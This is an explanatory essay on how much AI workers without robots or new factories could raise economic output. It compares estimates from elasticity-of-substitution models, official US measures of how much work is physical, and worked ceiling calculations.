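# How far AI workers can raise output without robots, factories and machine tools

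## Why AI workers may need machines, factories and transport

A company that has trained an artificial intelligence (AI) system can run as many copies as it has chips for. It can't copy trucks, furnaces or human hands that way, and much of what an economy produces requires them. Economists and AI researchers have therefore tried to estimate how far AI that acts only through a computer can raise output while machines and buildings stay much as they are. Their estimates range from a gain of a percent or two of national income to a tenfold rise in physical production. They differ partly because the researchers disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

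Cognitive work here means tasks that people can do entirely through a computer or a remote conversation, such as drafting a contract or fixing a program. Physical work needs a body or a machine at the place where the work happens, even if it also takes a lot of thought, so surgery counts as physical. An AI worker is a running copy of an AI system that does work through a computer and has no body of its own. Physical capital means the machines, buildings, vehicles, power plants and other durable things that firms use in production, including computers. Each AI worker uses part of a data center's capacity, so the number of AI workers depends on one kind of physical capital.

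### How fast each side grows

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated how many AI workers the chips of the next few years could support. They estimated the number of chips from projected shipments, for 2025 through 2027, of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips can be made. They then multiplied that number by how many sessions of a leading model one chip can run at once. This gave tens to hundreds of millions of AI workers. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that is cheaper to run, the same chips could support about 1.9 billion AI workers.

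Those figures count hours, and an hour from an AI worker may be worth more or less than an hour from a person. They also assume that every chip runs AI workers, but companies need many of their chips to train new models. In estimating revenue, Li and Bye conservatively assume that only a fifth of the computing power serves paying customers. Applying that share to the hours reduces the range to between 28 million and 140 million employees, which is still comparable to the American knowledge workforce.

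The supply is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* overview, the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The total stock, which determines how many AI workers can run at once, roughly tripled during 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. The capacity to run AI has grown faster than raw computing power because newer chips have also improved in other ways that matter for running AI, such as memory. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

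Most physical capital grows much more slowly. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), capital input in American private business outside farming rose 2.7% in both 2024 and 2025. *Total Factor Productivity* (2025) had originally put the 2024 figure at 2.9%. Capital input is the flow of services firms get from their assets, weighting each asset by what it would cost to rent.

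Even 2.7% overstates the growth of physical capital, because the bureau also counts software, research and artistic works as capital. Together these accounted for 1.6 of the 2.7 percentage points in 2024. The bureau's more detailed tables show lower growth rates for machines and buildings.

| | Growth in the year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI computing power, 2025 | about 200% | about 8 months |
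| US software, 2024 | 9.6% | about 8 years |
| US capital input of all kinds, 2024 | 2.7% | about 26 years |
| US equipment, 2024 | 1.9% | about 37 years |
| US structures, 2024 | 1.1% | about 63 years |

The American rates reflect what firms chose to invest, and firms may have been able to invest faster. During the 1990s capital input grew 4.7% a year. AI chips are physical capital, and their stock tripled in a year once enough money went into them. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) explain in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that an economy can always build more machines over the long run, but over a few years capital adjusts slowly and its owners collect part of the gain from AI as a higher return. Treating physical capital as fixed is therefore a simplification that suits a short period, and part of making an estimate is working out how long that period lasts.

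### Complements and substitutes

A haulage firm with ten trucks and ten drivers could use an eleventh driver to cover for sick colleagues or take a truck out at night. Thirty drivers might keep all ten trucks on the road around the clock. A hundredth driver would have no truck to drive, and so would add nothing until the firm bought more. Drivers and trucks are complements, so having more of one raises the value of the other, and a shortage of either limits output. Two makes of truck are substitutes, because if one gets expensive, the firm can buy the other and carry the same freight.

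An AI worker dispatching trucks could plan better routes and reduce empty return trips, and a hundred AI workers might do better still. Eventually, though, every truck will be full and moving, and further planning will improve little.

*Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) argues that all production takes a physical action and a set of instructions for that action. This division suits the present problem better than the usual one between capital and labor. Machines and human muscle can replace each other in performing the action, and human thought and computer programs can replace each other in supplying the instructions. But no quantity of instructions makes up for having nothing to carry them out, and in the paper's model output is zero if either the action or the instructions are missing. Because a person supplies both at once, the distinction was hard to see in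 the data before computers.

Körding and Marinescu make a similar distinction in *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, using a baseball batter as an analogy. A better brain helps the batter predict where the ball will go, but some balls are out of reach and others come too fast, so each increase in intelligence helps less than the last. They call this intelligence saturation. Their working paper, *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, derives it from the assumption that intelligence and physical inputs are complements. Under that assumption, the result holds no matter how fast AI improves.

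The conclusion depends mostly on that assumption. Economists express it as the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements in the sense meant here, and output approaches a ceiling as one input grows while the other stays fixed. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and output can keep rising. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5, but they report published estimates both below and above 1.

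AI workers can probably substitute for some physical inputs. For example, a video call can replace some visits, and a cleverer design can use less steel. Körding and Marinescu accept that their whole argument depends on how far such substitution can go, and they want economists to measure it. An economy has more ways around a shortage than a single firm with ten trucks, so it is less obvious that substitution is low across the economy than the trucking example suggests.

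### Three questions that people run together

With the machines that exist today, AI workers can raise output to a higher level by improving schedules, designs and routes, but the gains taper off as physical inputs run short. Korinek and colleagues mostly model this case, though they let capital grow somewhat in response to higher returns. In their modest scenario, gross domestic product (GDP) in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI. In their extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP is 32% higher. They stop at 2030 largely because they leave out rapid advances in robotics.

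*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a much larger figure. It estimates that physical output might rise about tenfold if AI systems directed human manual workers in real time and reorganized their firms, and if many office workers moved into manual jobs. Forethought describes this estimate as rough and reaches it by multiplying three loose guesses, so it deserves much less weight than its size might suggest.

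How fast people and AI workers can build more machines depends on parts, sites, power and construction crews. Körding and Marinescu cite an average of 25.6 months to complete a manufacturing project worth more than $100 million. Forethought expects that even after someone perfects a humanoid robot (a general-purpose robot built roughly to human shape), factories would take years to produce millions of them. Better planning can shorten some of this time, but builders must still wait for concrete to cure.

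If robots could do all the physical work of making robots, including making the parts, the factories and the machines inside the factories, physical capital would grow from its own output and no longer be limited by human manual labour. Forethought tentatively estimates that the first doublings under those conditions would take around a year each, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots. Growiec and colleagues also expect full automation eventually, with economic growth speeding up by an order of magnitude, even though their model is built on complementarity.

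Some of the apparent conflict between these writers comes from treating separate questions as one. Körding and Marinescu point out that nobody can build a car with computation alone. Forethought's account is consistent with this, since robots do the building in it. They disagree about how long physical inputs will stay scarce. It would be a mistake to use a ceiling calculated for today's machines as a forecast for 2040, or a doubling time for self-building factories as a forecast for next year.

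### The link to chip export controls

The same distinctions matter for the dispute over export controls, the American rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. IFP, a think tank in Washington, argues that withholding powerful chips such as Nvidia's B30A is the best short-term way to maximize the American advantage in computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Every AI worker needs time on a chip, so these shares limit how many each country can run. But if cognitive and physical work are complements, seven times as many AI workers bring less than seven times the gain, other things equal, and a country with more factories for them to direct gets more out of each one. This suggests that the United States cannot turn its whole lead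 in chips into output without industry to match. It also suggests that a country with plenty of industry and few chips loses more from each chip withheld, so the argument does not clearly favor either side of the dispute. Chips do look scarce worldwide for now. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found demand for tokens, the units of text that AI models process, growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

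### What AI can do in late 2026

AI is strong at computer work and getting stronger, and people are giving it longer jobs. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating coding and other office tasks. Active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Over the same months, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. These figures describe what users requested and don't measure how well Codex did the work.

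Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested the quality of AI work by giving leading models regular tasks from their own office, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grading the results by the standard they apply to staff. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, so a person still had to check and repair the work. The models did better on clearly defined jobs such as coding and data analysis than on jobs that call for judgment. The test no longer included making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. The ceiling calculation's assumption of unlimited, fully competent AI workers is therefore not yet true, though the gap is shrinking.

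Robots lag well behind AI software. Forethought argues that this is because physical tasks are more varied, data on how people perform them is expensive to collect, and the real world adds frictions that virtual tasks avoid. It estimates that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, while AI algorithms do so in a year or less. An AI worker that can plan a gearbox's production in an afternoon still needs people and conventional machines to make it.

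### The order of an estimate

An analyst first sorts work into cognitive and physical, because AI workers can directly take over only the cognitive part. The analyst then uses the share of each to estimate the output ceiling, which is the most that output could reach if cognitive work became unlimited and physical inputs stayed fixed. Existing plants usually have some slack, such as idle shifts and poorly planned production runs, so the analyst also checks how much more they could make with their current equipment.

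The analyst next estimates how fast physical capacity can grow by counting the robots in use and the number that factories can add each year, and by identifying which parts, machine tools or transport links would run short first. The same counts for each country allow a comparison of the United States and China as places to put AI workers to use. The analyst then uses construction times for factories, power supply and chip plants to estimate when planned projects could be finished. The projection of how fast an automated economy could expand its own capital comes late in the sequence because it compounds growth over many years, along with any error left over from the earlier steps.

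## Sorting work by whether it needs physical action

To estimate how much AI workers can add to output, an analyst first needs the share of work that requires a body or a machine on site. Official US statistics don't report this share, so analysts infer it from government surveys run for other purposes, such as judging disability claims. Their estimates range from about 30% to nearly 70%, depending mostly on how each survey defines physical work and whether the analyst counts jobs or wages.

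The division into cognitive and physical work applies best to single tasks, because most jobs contain both. But most available data describe whole jobs, which causes many of the problems below.

### What the common measures count

*(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* gives four figures for the United States in 2023. That year, 29.6% of workers needed to use their feet or legs, and 34.0% did no keyboarding. Manual occupations, which include construction, factory, transport, cleaning and kitchen jobs, accounted for 44% of employment but only 30% of earnings. The paper's model uses the lowest of the four figures, 29.6%.

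Three of the four figures are close to 30%, and Körding and Marinescu conclude that other definitions would give similar results. But the agreement looks partly accidental, because the three figures count quite different things and each leaves out a lot of physical work.

The first two come from the Occupational Requirements Survey, which asks employers what their jobs demand. Its closest item to "feet or legs" is foot and leg controls, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey Collection Manual* (2023) defines as moving machine controls with the feet or legs, such as pressing a gas pedal. The 29.6% probably counts workers who do this. It is only a little above the 26.7% of workers whose jobs required driving in 2024, according to the bureau's *Civilian workers*. If the 29.6% does count use of these controls, it leaves out a waiter who walks all day and includes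 a computer consultant who drives to the airport.

A count of everyone who works on their feet would be much higher. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *On average, workers spent 44.9 percent of the workday sitting in 2025* (2026), Americans spent 55.1% of their working time standing. Time spent standing isn't a good measure of physical work either, since truck drivers do physical work while sitting.

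Keyboarding has a similar problem. Typing up notes after each visit puts a nurse outside the 34.0%, even though most of the job happens at the bedside.

The manual occupations don't include doctors, nurses and teachers, although Körding and Marinescu class surgery and classroom teaching as physical. Adding healthcare practitioners and educators, using the wage data in their appendix, raises the physical share to 56% of employment and 46% of earnings. Some people in those two groups could work remotely, but the total still omits cashiers and shop assistants, who mostly couldn't. So 46% of earnings fits Körding and Marinescu's definition much better than 30% does.

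### Which jobs people can do at home

In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) used two surveys in which American workers describe their jobs, covering nearly 1,000 occupations. They drew up 15 conditions that would rule out working from home, such as spending most of the day walking, wearing protective equipment most of the time, or doing work in which handling objects is very important. If an occupation met any of these conditions, they classed it as impossible to do entirely at home. They then matched the occupations to official data on jobs and wages.

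By this method, people could do 37% of American jobs entirely at home, which paid 46% of wages. The remaining 63% of jobs and 54% of wages are one measure of physical work.

The method classifies some occupations oddly, listing childcare workers as able to work from home and travel agents as unable to. Dingel and Neiman reversed both when they each sorted the occupations by hand. The classification of teachers affects the total more. The method treats 98% of them as able to work from home, which seemed sensible in the spring of 2020, when many schools were teaching online. Counting teaching as physical work instead lowers the share of jobs that people can do at home by about six percentage points.

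| Measure of physical work in the US | Share of jobs | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Needs feet or legs | 29.6% | not reported |
| No keyboarding | 34.0% | not reported |
| Manual occupations | 44% | 30% |
| Manual occupations, healthcare practitioners and educators | 56% | 46% |
| Impossible to do entirely at home | 63% | 54% |
| The same, with educators counted as physical | 69% | about 60% |

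For a wage-based estimate, about half is a reasonable starting value for the United States, with 40% and 60% as alternatives to test. The last two rows probably overstate the physical share, because they count a whole job as physical even if much of it is paperwork. The first three understate it for the reasons above.

Körding and Marinescu also cite Barrero, Bloom and Davis for the figure that 60% of workers could telework at the height of the pandemic, which would leave 40% on the physical side. Other surveys from the time found less remote work. Dingel and Neiman mention one in which nearly half of respondents were working from home in early April 2020, and another in which 35% worked entirely from home that May. These lower figures suggest that 60% is a high estimate of cognitive work.

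Current telework figures are lower still, but they measure how many people telework, not how many could. In 2025, 22.4% of people at work teleworked for at least some of their hours, and 10.5% for all of them, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People at work by telework status, usual full- or part-time status, occupation*. Even in computer and mathematical occupations, where Dingel and Neiman judged every job feasible at home, only 65.4% teleworked at all. Much of the gap presumably reflects what employers and workers prefer. An AI worker has no such preference, so cognitive work that people do in an office still counts as cognitive.

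The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey* gives a figure of 14.7% for 2025, but it counts only jobs in which the employer routinely permits telework. The same survey gave 11.4% for 2023, according to the Bureau's *ORS Occupational Profiles*. The two figures don't establish a trend, because the Bureau advises against comparing the survey's results across years.

Data on who uses AI are consistent with the telework classifications. Körding and Marinescu cite two 2025 studies, by Handa and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude and by Tomlinson and colleagues on Microsoft's Copilot. Both found the tools less used or less applicable in physical occupations such as transport, food preparation and healthcare support. Usage data can help check a classification but can't replace one. An occupation may use little AI because its firms are slow to adopt it, and a nurse who drafts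 notes with a chatbot counts as a user even though nursing requires physical work. The studies are also dated, because the use of tools such as Codex has grown quickly since.

### Jobs, tasks, hours and wages

Counting jobs gives a dishwasher the same weight as a surgeon, and counting tasks gives a five-minute phone call as much weight as a five-hour operation. Counting hours accounts for how long tasks take but still treats everyone's hour as equally productive.

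Wages are a better basis for an output estimate than job counts because, in a competitive labor market, an hour's wage is roughly what that hour adds to output. In the 2023 data that Körding and Marinescu use, managers hold 6.9% of jobs and receive 14.5% of earnings, while food preparation and serving workers hold 8.7% of jobs and receive 4.6% of earnings. Remote work tends to pay more, so the physical share is lower by wages than by jobs in every row of the table that has both figures.

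Wages are an imperfect guide because many employers pay workers less than the value they add per hour. If that gap is wider in physical jobs than in cognitive ones, wages understate the physical share. Wages also exclude what firms pay for machines and buildings, which an analyst has to add to the physical side when calculating the output ceiling.

### An accountant, a surgeon and a machinist

Suppose an economy consists of one accountant, one surgeon and one machinist, each working 40 hours a week. The hours below are invented, but the same sorting would work with real ones.

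| Worker | Task | Hours | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | Prepare accounts and tax returns | 26 | Cognitive |
| Accountant | Advise clients by phone and email | 10 | Cognitive |
| Accountant | Count stock in a client's warehouse | 4 | Physical |
| Surgeon | Operate | 16 | Physical |
| Surgeon | Examine patients | 8 | Physical |
| Surgeon | Read scans and plan operations | 8 | Cognitive |
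| Surgeon | Write notes and letters | 8 | Cognitive |
| Machinist | Set up the machine and load metal | 14 | Physical |
| Machinist | Watch the cutting and change worn tools | 10 | Physical |
| Machinist | Measure finished parts | 8 | Physical |
| Machinist | Program the machine | 8 | Cognitive |

Most of an accountant's week is cognitive, but someone has to go to the warehouse to check the stock. A surgeon can read a scan anywhere because it arrives as a file. Operating takes at least as much thought, but it is physical because the surgeon has to work on the patient's body. A machinist may judge from the sound of the cut that a tool is wearing out, which takes skill but also requires standing near the machine. Programming the machine needs only a drawing and a computer.

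If the analyst classifies each job by its largest part, two of the three jobs (67%) are physical. Six of the 11 tasks (55%) and 60 of the 120 hours (50%) are physical.

To measure the physical share by wages, suppose the accountant earns $40 an hour, the surgeon $150 and the machinist $25. Together they earn $8,600 a week, of which $4,560, or 53%, pays for physical hours. If the analyst uses wages but doesn't split the jobs into tasks, the surgeon's whole salary counts as physical and the share rises to 81%. Splitting jobs can therefore matter more than choosing between hours and wages, especially for well-paid jobs with a lot of desk work.

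The real classifications have the same weakness. Dingel and Neiman judged that 88% of business and financial jobs could be done at home, against 5% of healthcare practitioners' jobs and 1% of production jobs. The 88% is close to the accountant's 90% cognitive hours, but applying the 5% to the surgeon would leave out nearly all of the 16 hours spent on scans, planning and letters. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 13.1% of healthcare practitioners teleworked for at least part of the week in 2025, so some of this work already happens away from patients.

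Even a task-by-task split assumes that all of a person's hours are worth the same. An hour in the operating theater may well be worth more than an hour writing letters, but the hospital pays one salary for both. An analyst who suspects a large difference can try a higher value for the physical hours and see how much the result changes.

### Mistakes in using the share

Work that takes a lot of thought can't always be done remotely. Labor economists often divide occupations into cognitive and manual ones, which groups surgeons and dentists with accountants. The 30% figure for manual earnings uses this division, so it leaves out physical work in occupations classed as cognitive. Pharmacists, for example, need years of training, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that they spend 72.3% of the workday on their feet.

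Official telework categories can overstate or understate how much of a job can be done remotely, because they classify each job by its main purpose. The Bureau of Labor Statistics tells its interviewers to record a lawyer as able to telework despite court appearances, and a visiting nurse as unable to telework even if she does paperwork and schedules appointments from home. An analyst who relies on these categories for a large occupation should examine its tasks separately.

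Remote jobs that direct physical work also depend on it. In 2025, 19.7% of people in manufacturing teleworked at least some of the time, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, compared with 4.9% of people in production occupations. Many of the teleworkers in manufacturing presumably design products, buy materials or schedule production. Dingel and Neiman found that jobs that can be done at home accounted for 36% of manufacturing wages. AI workers might be able to do much of that work, but a car plant with ten times as many purchasing clerks would not make ten times as many cars. Writing about lockdowns, Dingel and Neiman similarly warn that jobs that can be done at home and jobs that can't probably depend on each other, and that their shares don't translate directly into output.

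It therefore helps to record whether each block of cognitive work goes directly to customers or into a physical process. Customers use tax advice directly, so more of it is useful as long as they want more, but a production schedule is useful only to the extent that the factory can carry it out.

The split can also change as firms redesign tasks. The accountant's client could put cameras in the warehouse, and software could then do most of the counting. A probe inside the machine tool could take some of the machinist's measurements. Both changes would move work to the cognitive side, but the firm would have to buy and install equipment first. Körding and Marinescu expect the boundary to shift, and suggest that if robots take over physical tasks, the same model could divide work into what machines do and what only people do.

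Redesigning work can also lower its quality. Schools moved teaching online within weeks in 2020, but Körding and Marinescu note that districts with remote learning had significantly worse results. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that by 2025 only 15.0% of people in education, training and library occupations teleworked at all. So a task that can move online in an emergency may still count as physical if customers want it done in person. For a short-run estimate, an analyst can keep today's split between physical and cognitive work, then test how the result changes if a tenth of physical wages is reclassified as cognitive.

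The American split doesn't apply to other countries either. Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to 85 other economies and found that people could do more than 40% of jobs at home in Sweden and Britain, but fewer than 25% in Mexico and Turkey. These figures may be too high for poorer countries, because Dingel and Neiman assumed that each occupation involves the same tasks everywhere as in the United States. Saltiel used surveys of workers' actual tasks in Ghana and found a share of about 5%, compared with 14% by Dingel and Neiman's method. A comparison of the United States and China therefore needs a separate estimate for China, preferably from Chinese data on what workers do.

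## Calculating how much AI can add while physical capital is fixed

Knowing that half of all work is physical doesn't tell an analyst how much AI workers can add to output. The answer also depends on how well cognitive work can stand in for physical work when physical work runs short. Economists combine the two with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The usual one for this problem is

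Y = [tP^r + (1 − t)I^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output, P is physical input (machines, buildings and human physical labor), and I is cognitive input (the cognitive work of people and AI workers). P and I both start at 1, and so does Y, so a later Y of 2 means twice today's output. The number t is the share of income that goes to physical input at the start, assuming each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output. The number r is (s − 1)/s, where s is the elasticity of substitution.

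### Working out the ceiling

Suppose the elasticity is 0.6 and half of income goes to physical input. Then r is −2/3 and 1/r is −1.5. If cognitive input rises tenfold, I^r is 10 to the power −2/3, or 0.215. Half of that is 0.108, and adding 0.5 for physical input gives 0.608. Raising 0.608 to the power −1.5 gives 2.11, so output roughly doubles. If cognitive input rises a hundredfold, output rises to 2.64 times its original level.

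When r is negative, each term in the brackets shrinks as its input grows. As cognitive work grows without limit, the second term approaches zero, leaving only t. Output therefore approaches a ceiling of t^(1/r), which in this case is 0.5 to the power −1.5, or 2.83. The ceiling rises in proportion to physical input, so 10% more machines and manual labor would lift it from 2.83 to 3.11.

The table gives output as a multiple of today's for three values of t, with the elasticity at 0.6.

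| Physical share of income (t) | Ten times the cognitive work | A hundred times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 2.83 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.66 | 1.7 |

Most of the gain comes early. In the middle row, the first doubling of cognitive work adds 36% to output. Raising cognitive work from ten times to a hundred times its original level adds 25%, and all further increases together add only another 7%.

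The variable I measures all useful cognitive work, including what people do, not the number of AI workers. If AI workers did as much cognitive work as people do now, and people kept doing theirs, I would be 2. For I to reach 10, AI workers would have to do nine times as much cognitive work as the whole human workforce does now.

### Including the income of capital

The starting value for physical work, about half, is a share of wages, but t is a share of all income. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts labor's share of American GDP at around two-thirds. If half of that pays for physical work, physical labor receives a third of GDP and capital receives another third, so t, their sum, is about two-thirds. At an elasticity of 0.6, the ceiling is then 1.84 instead of 2.83.

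Two-thirds is probably a little high, because some of capital's income comes from software and patents, which belong on the cognitive side. Setting t at 0.6 to allow for them gives a ceiling of 2.15. With either value, an analyst who uses the wage share in the formula will overstate how much AI workers can raise output.

### How the ceiling disappears

When the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = P^t × I^(1 − t), and output keeps growing as I grows. When the elasticity is above 1, r is positive, so the cognitive term rises without limit instead of shrinking to zero. The next table shows how output changes with the elasticity when t is 0.5.

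| Elasticity (s) | Ten times the cognitive work | A hundred times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0.6 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 2.83 |
| 0.75 | 2.55 | 4.46 | 8.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 7.47 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10.0 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.3 | no ceiling |

The ceiling, in the last column, is far more sensitive to the elasticity than the other results are. Raising the elasticity from 0.6 to 0.9 multiplies the ceiling by 180 but raises the result for a tenfold increase by only about 40%. At 0.9 the ceiling is too high to have any practical meaning, so an estimate should also include the output from a plausible amount of cognitive work.

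You can also check whether an elasticity above 1 is sensible by setting P to zero. The formula still gives positive output, which implies that an economy could run on cognitive work alone. That might be nearly true of a translation agency, but it can't be true of food or housing.

### Körding and Marinescu's model

The working paper *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* uses this formula for the economy as a whole but also models how each input is produced. Physical capital and workers produce the physical input, and AI capital and workers produce the cognitive input. Workers move between the two sides until both pay the same wage. As AI takes over cognitive tasks, more workers do physical work.

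The cognitive layer comes from a 2024 model by Korinek and Suh, in which work consists of many tasks of differing complexity and AI takes over the simpler ones first. Korinek and Suh applied the model to the whole economy, but Körding and Marinescu apply it only to cognitive tasks because they think machines replace people much more slowly in physical ones. They also assume slightly diminishing returns, so doubling both AI capital and cognitive labor multiplies cognitive output by about 1.92.

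People who lose desk jobs can raise the ceiling by taking physical ones, but not by much if they have to share the existing machines. The model starts with 30% of workers doing physical work. Moving everyone else into physical work would more than triple that workforce, but with the paper's parameter values, physical output would rise only about 70%.

The model's main results are about wages. Abundant cognitive work raises wages by making each physical worker more productive, while displaced workers moving into physical jobs push wages down. In the baseline, where AI capital stays constant, wages rise at first and then fall as automation nears completion. If AI capital instead doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the automation period and then level off. A higher elasticity of substitution between physical and cognitive work raises output but lowers wages late in the process, because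 by then workers have moved into physical work, which AI can partly replace.

The weak point is the elasticity, which Körding and Marinescu acknowledge nobody has measured directly. They borrow 0.6 from Oberfield and Raval's study of how American manufacturers substitute between capital and labor, reasoning that capital is more like a physical input and labor more like a cognitive one. But by their own definitions, a welder does physical work. When a factory replaces the welder with a robot arm, it swaps one physical input for another, so the swap isn't evidence about whether better planning can replace either. The right number could be higher or lower than 0.6. Even within Oberfield and Raval's range of 0.5 to 0.7, the ceiling for t = 0.5 varies from 2 to 5.

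Körding and Marinescu also chose the paper's physical weight of 0.20, to illustrate the rise and fall of wages. Setting t to 0.20 in the simple formula gives a ceiling of about 11 times today's output, compared with 1.84 times for the two-thirds suggested by income data. The paper's argument that gains from AI will level off therefore doesn't by itself show that they will be small.

### Tasks as weak links

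The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a set of tasks instead of a combination of physical and cognitive inputs. Within any one task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Across tasks, the elasticity of substitution is well below 1, so a shortage of any one task limits how much the others can add to output. They call such tasks weak links. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

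Aghion, Jones and Jones used the same approach in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treated the pace of automation as given and assumed that people and machines stayed equally good at each task over time. They found that bottlenecks could limit growth, but that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated both production and research. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines improve over time, and firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person.

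Their calculation of what happens when some tasks become unlimited gives the same ceiling as the formula above. Software is about 2% of GDP, and making it unlimited would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less than 1% at 0.3, the value they prefer. They take cognitive labor to be a third of GDP and report that making all of it unlimited would raise GDP by 18% at 0.3, although the exact result from the formula is 19%. Output would be 1.5 times today's at 0.5 and 3.38 times at 0.75.

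A later version of the calculation also gives 19%, because a larger cognitive share and a lower elasticity happen to offset each other. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, describes an example in which AI replaces cognitive labor worth half of all inputs. An elasticity of 0.3 would then give 35%. Getting 19% requires an elasticity of 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post, attributes to the newer work.

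### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti also used the task model to work out how much automation contributed to past growth. They started with growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that increases in capital and labor don't explain. It averaged 1.2% a year in American private business from 1950 to 2023. They split this into a baseline, which includes any improvement in how well people do their tasks, and a boost from machines improving faster than people. The boost applies only to tasks that machines do, so they weighted it by capital's share of income, which averaged 35%.

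To find the baseline, they started with the 2.3% annual growth in labor's effective productivity and subtracted the part that came from concentrating workers on fewer tasks. They estimated that firms automated 1.7% of the tasks people still did each year. At an elasticity of 0.3, this adds about 2.4 percentage points a year, which leaves a baseline of −0.1%. Nearly all the productivity growth must then have come from machines, which by this accounting improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

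They next asked what would have happened if firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never automated another task. At least 87% of the productivity growth would have disappeared, because the machines would have improved only at a fixed set of tasks, and the tasks left to people would have limited output. AI workers confined to today's cognitive tasks would face a similar limit. To raise it, firms also have to automate tasks that people now do by hand.

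These figures depend heavily on the 1.7%. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks in each industry and judge what share was automated in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The results also vary with the elasticity. At 0.1 the lost growth is 57%, and at 0.5 it is 134%, meaning productivity would have fallen. Because the accounting assumes a value for the elasticity, it isn't evidence that the elasticity is low.

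Their better evidence is the history of spending on computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing substituted easily for other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their income on it. The share of income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but then fell to 3.0%. The formula predicts such a fall when the elasticity is below 1, because the price of an abundant complement falls faster than its quantity rises. Körding and Marinescu cite related evidence that information technology added no more than about one percentage point a year to growth, even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s.

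This computer data is more relevant to the question than studies of capital and labor in factories, because computers supply cognitive input. But for most of that period, computers did only a narrow set of cognitive tasks and needed people for the rest. A shortage of human thought partly limited their value, and AI workers can relieve that shortage. The data may therefore understate the future value of cognitive work as a whole.

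Jones and Tonetti also simulated the future, this time allowing capital to grow and research to be automated. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the existing trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, Jones showed newer results for this fast case, with growth reaching 13% a year by 2040. Growth accelerates gradually even in the fast case, because the last tasks to be automated limit how much the others can add to output. These figures are not comparable with the ceiling, which assumes that physical capital stays fixed.

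### Epoch AI's estimate from the pandemic

Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* gives a much higher estimate. It uses the same type of production function, with remote and non-remote workers as the two inputs. It assumes that 34% of job tasks are remote and that half of the remote workers displaced by AI move into non-remote jobs. If the amount of remote work rises by a factor of 100 to 1,000, GDP doubles at an elasticity of 0.5 and grows more than tenfold at an elasticity of 10. Epoch AI considers the larger increase more likely.

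The low case is close to Jones and Tonetti's result for the same elasticity. With 34% of work remote and nothing else changing, output can rise to at most 1.52 times its current level. If half of the displaced workers move into non-remote jobs, the non-remote workforce grows by 26% and the ceiling rises to 1.9 times. The low case is less pessimistic than it looks because Epoch AI's function counts only workers, so each newcomer adds as much as an existing worker even though there are no additional trucks or operating theaters.

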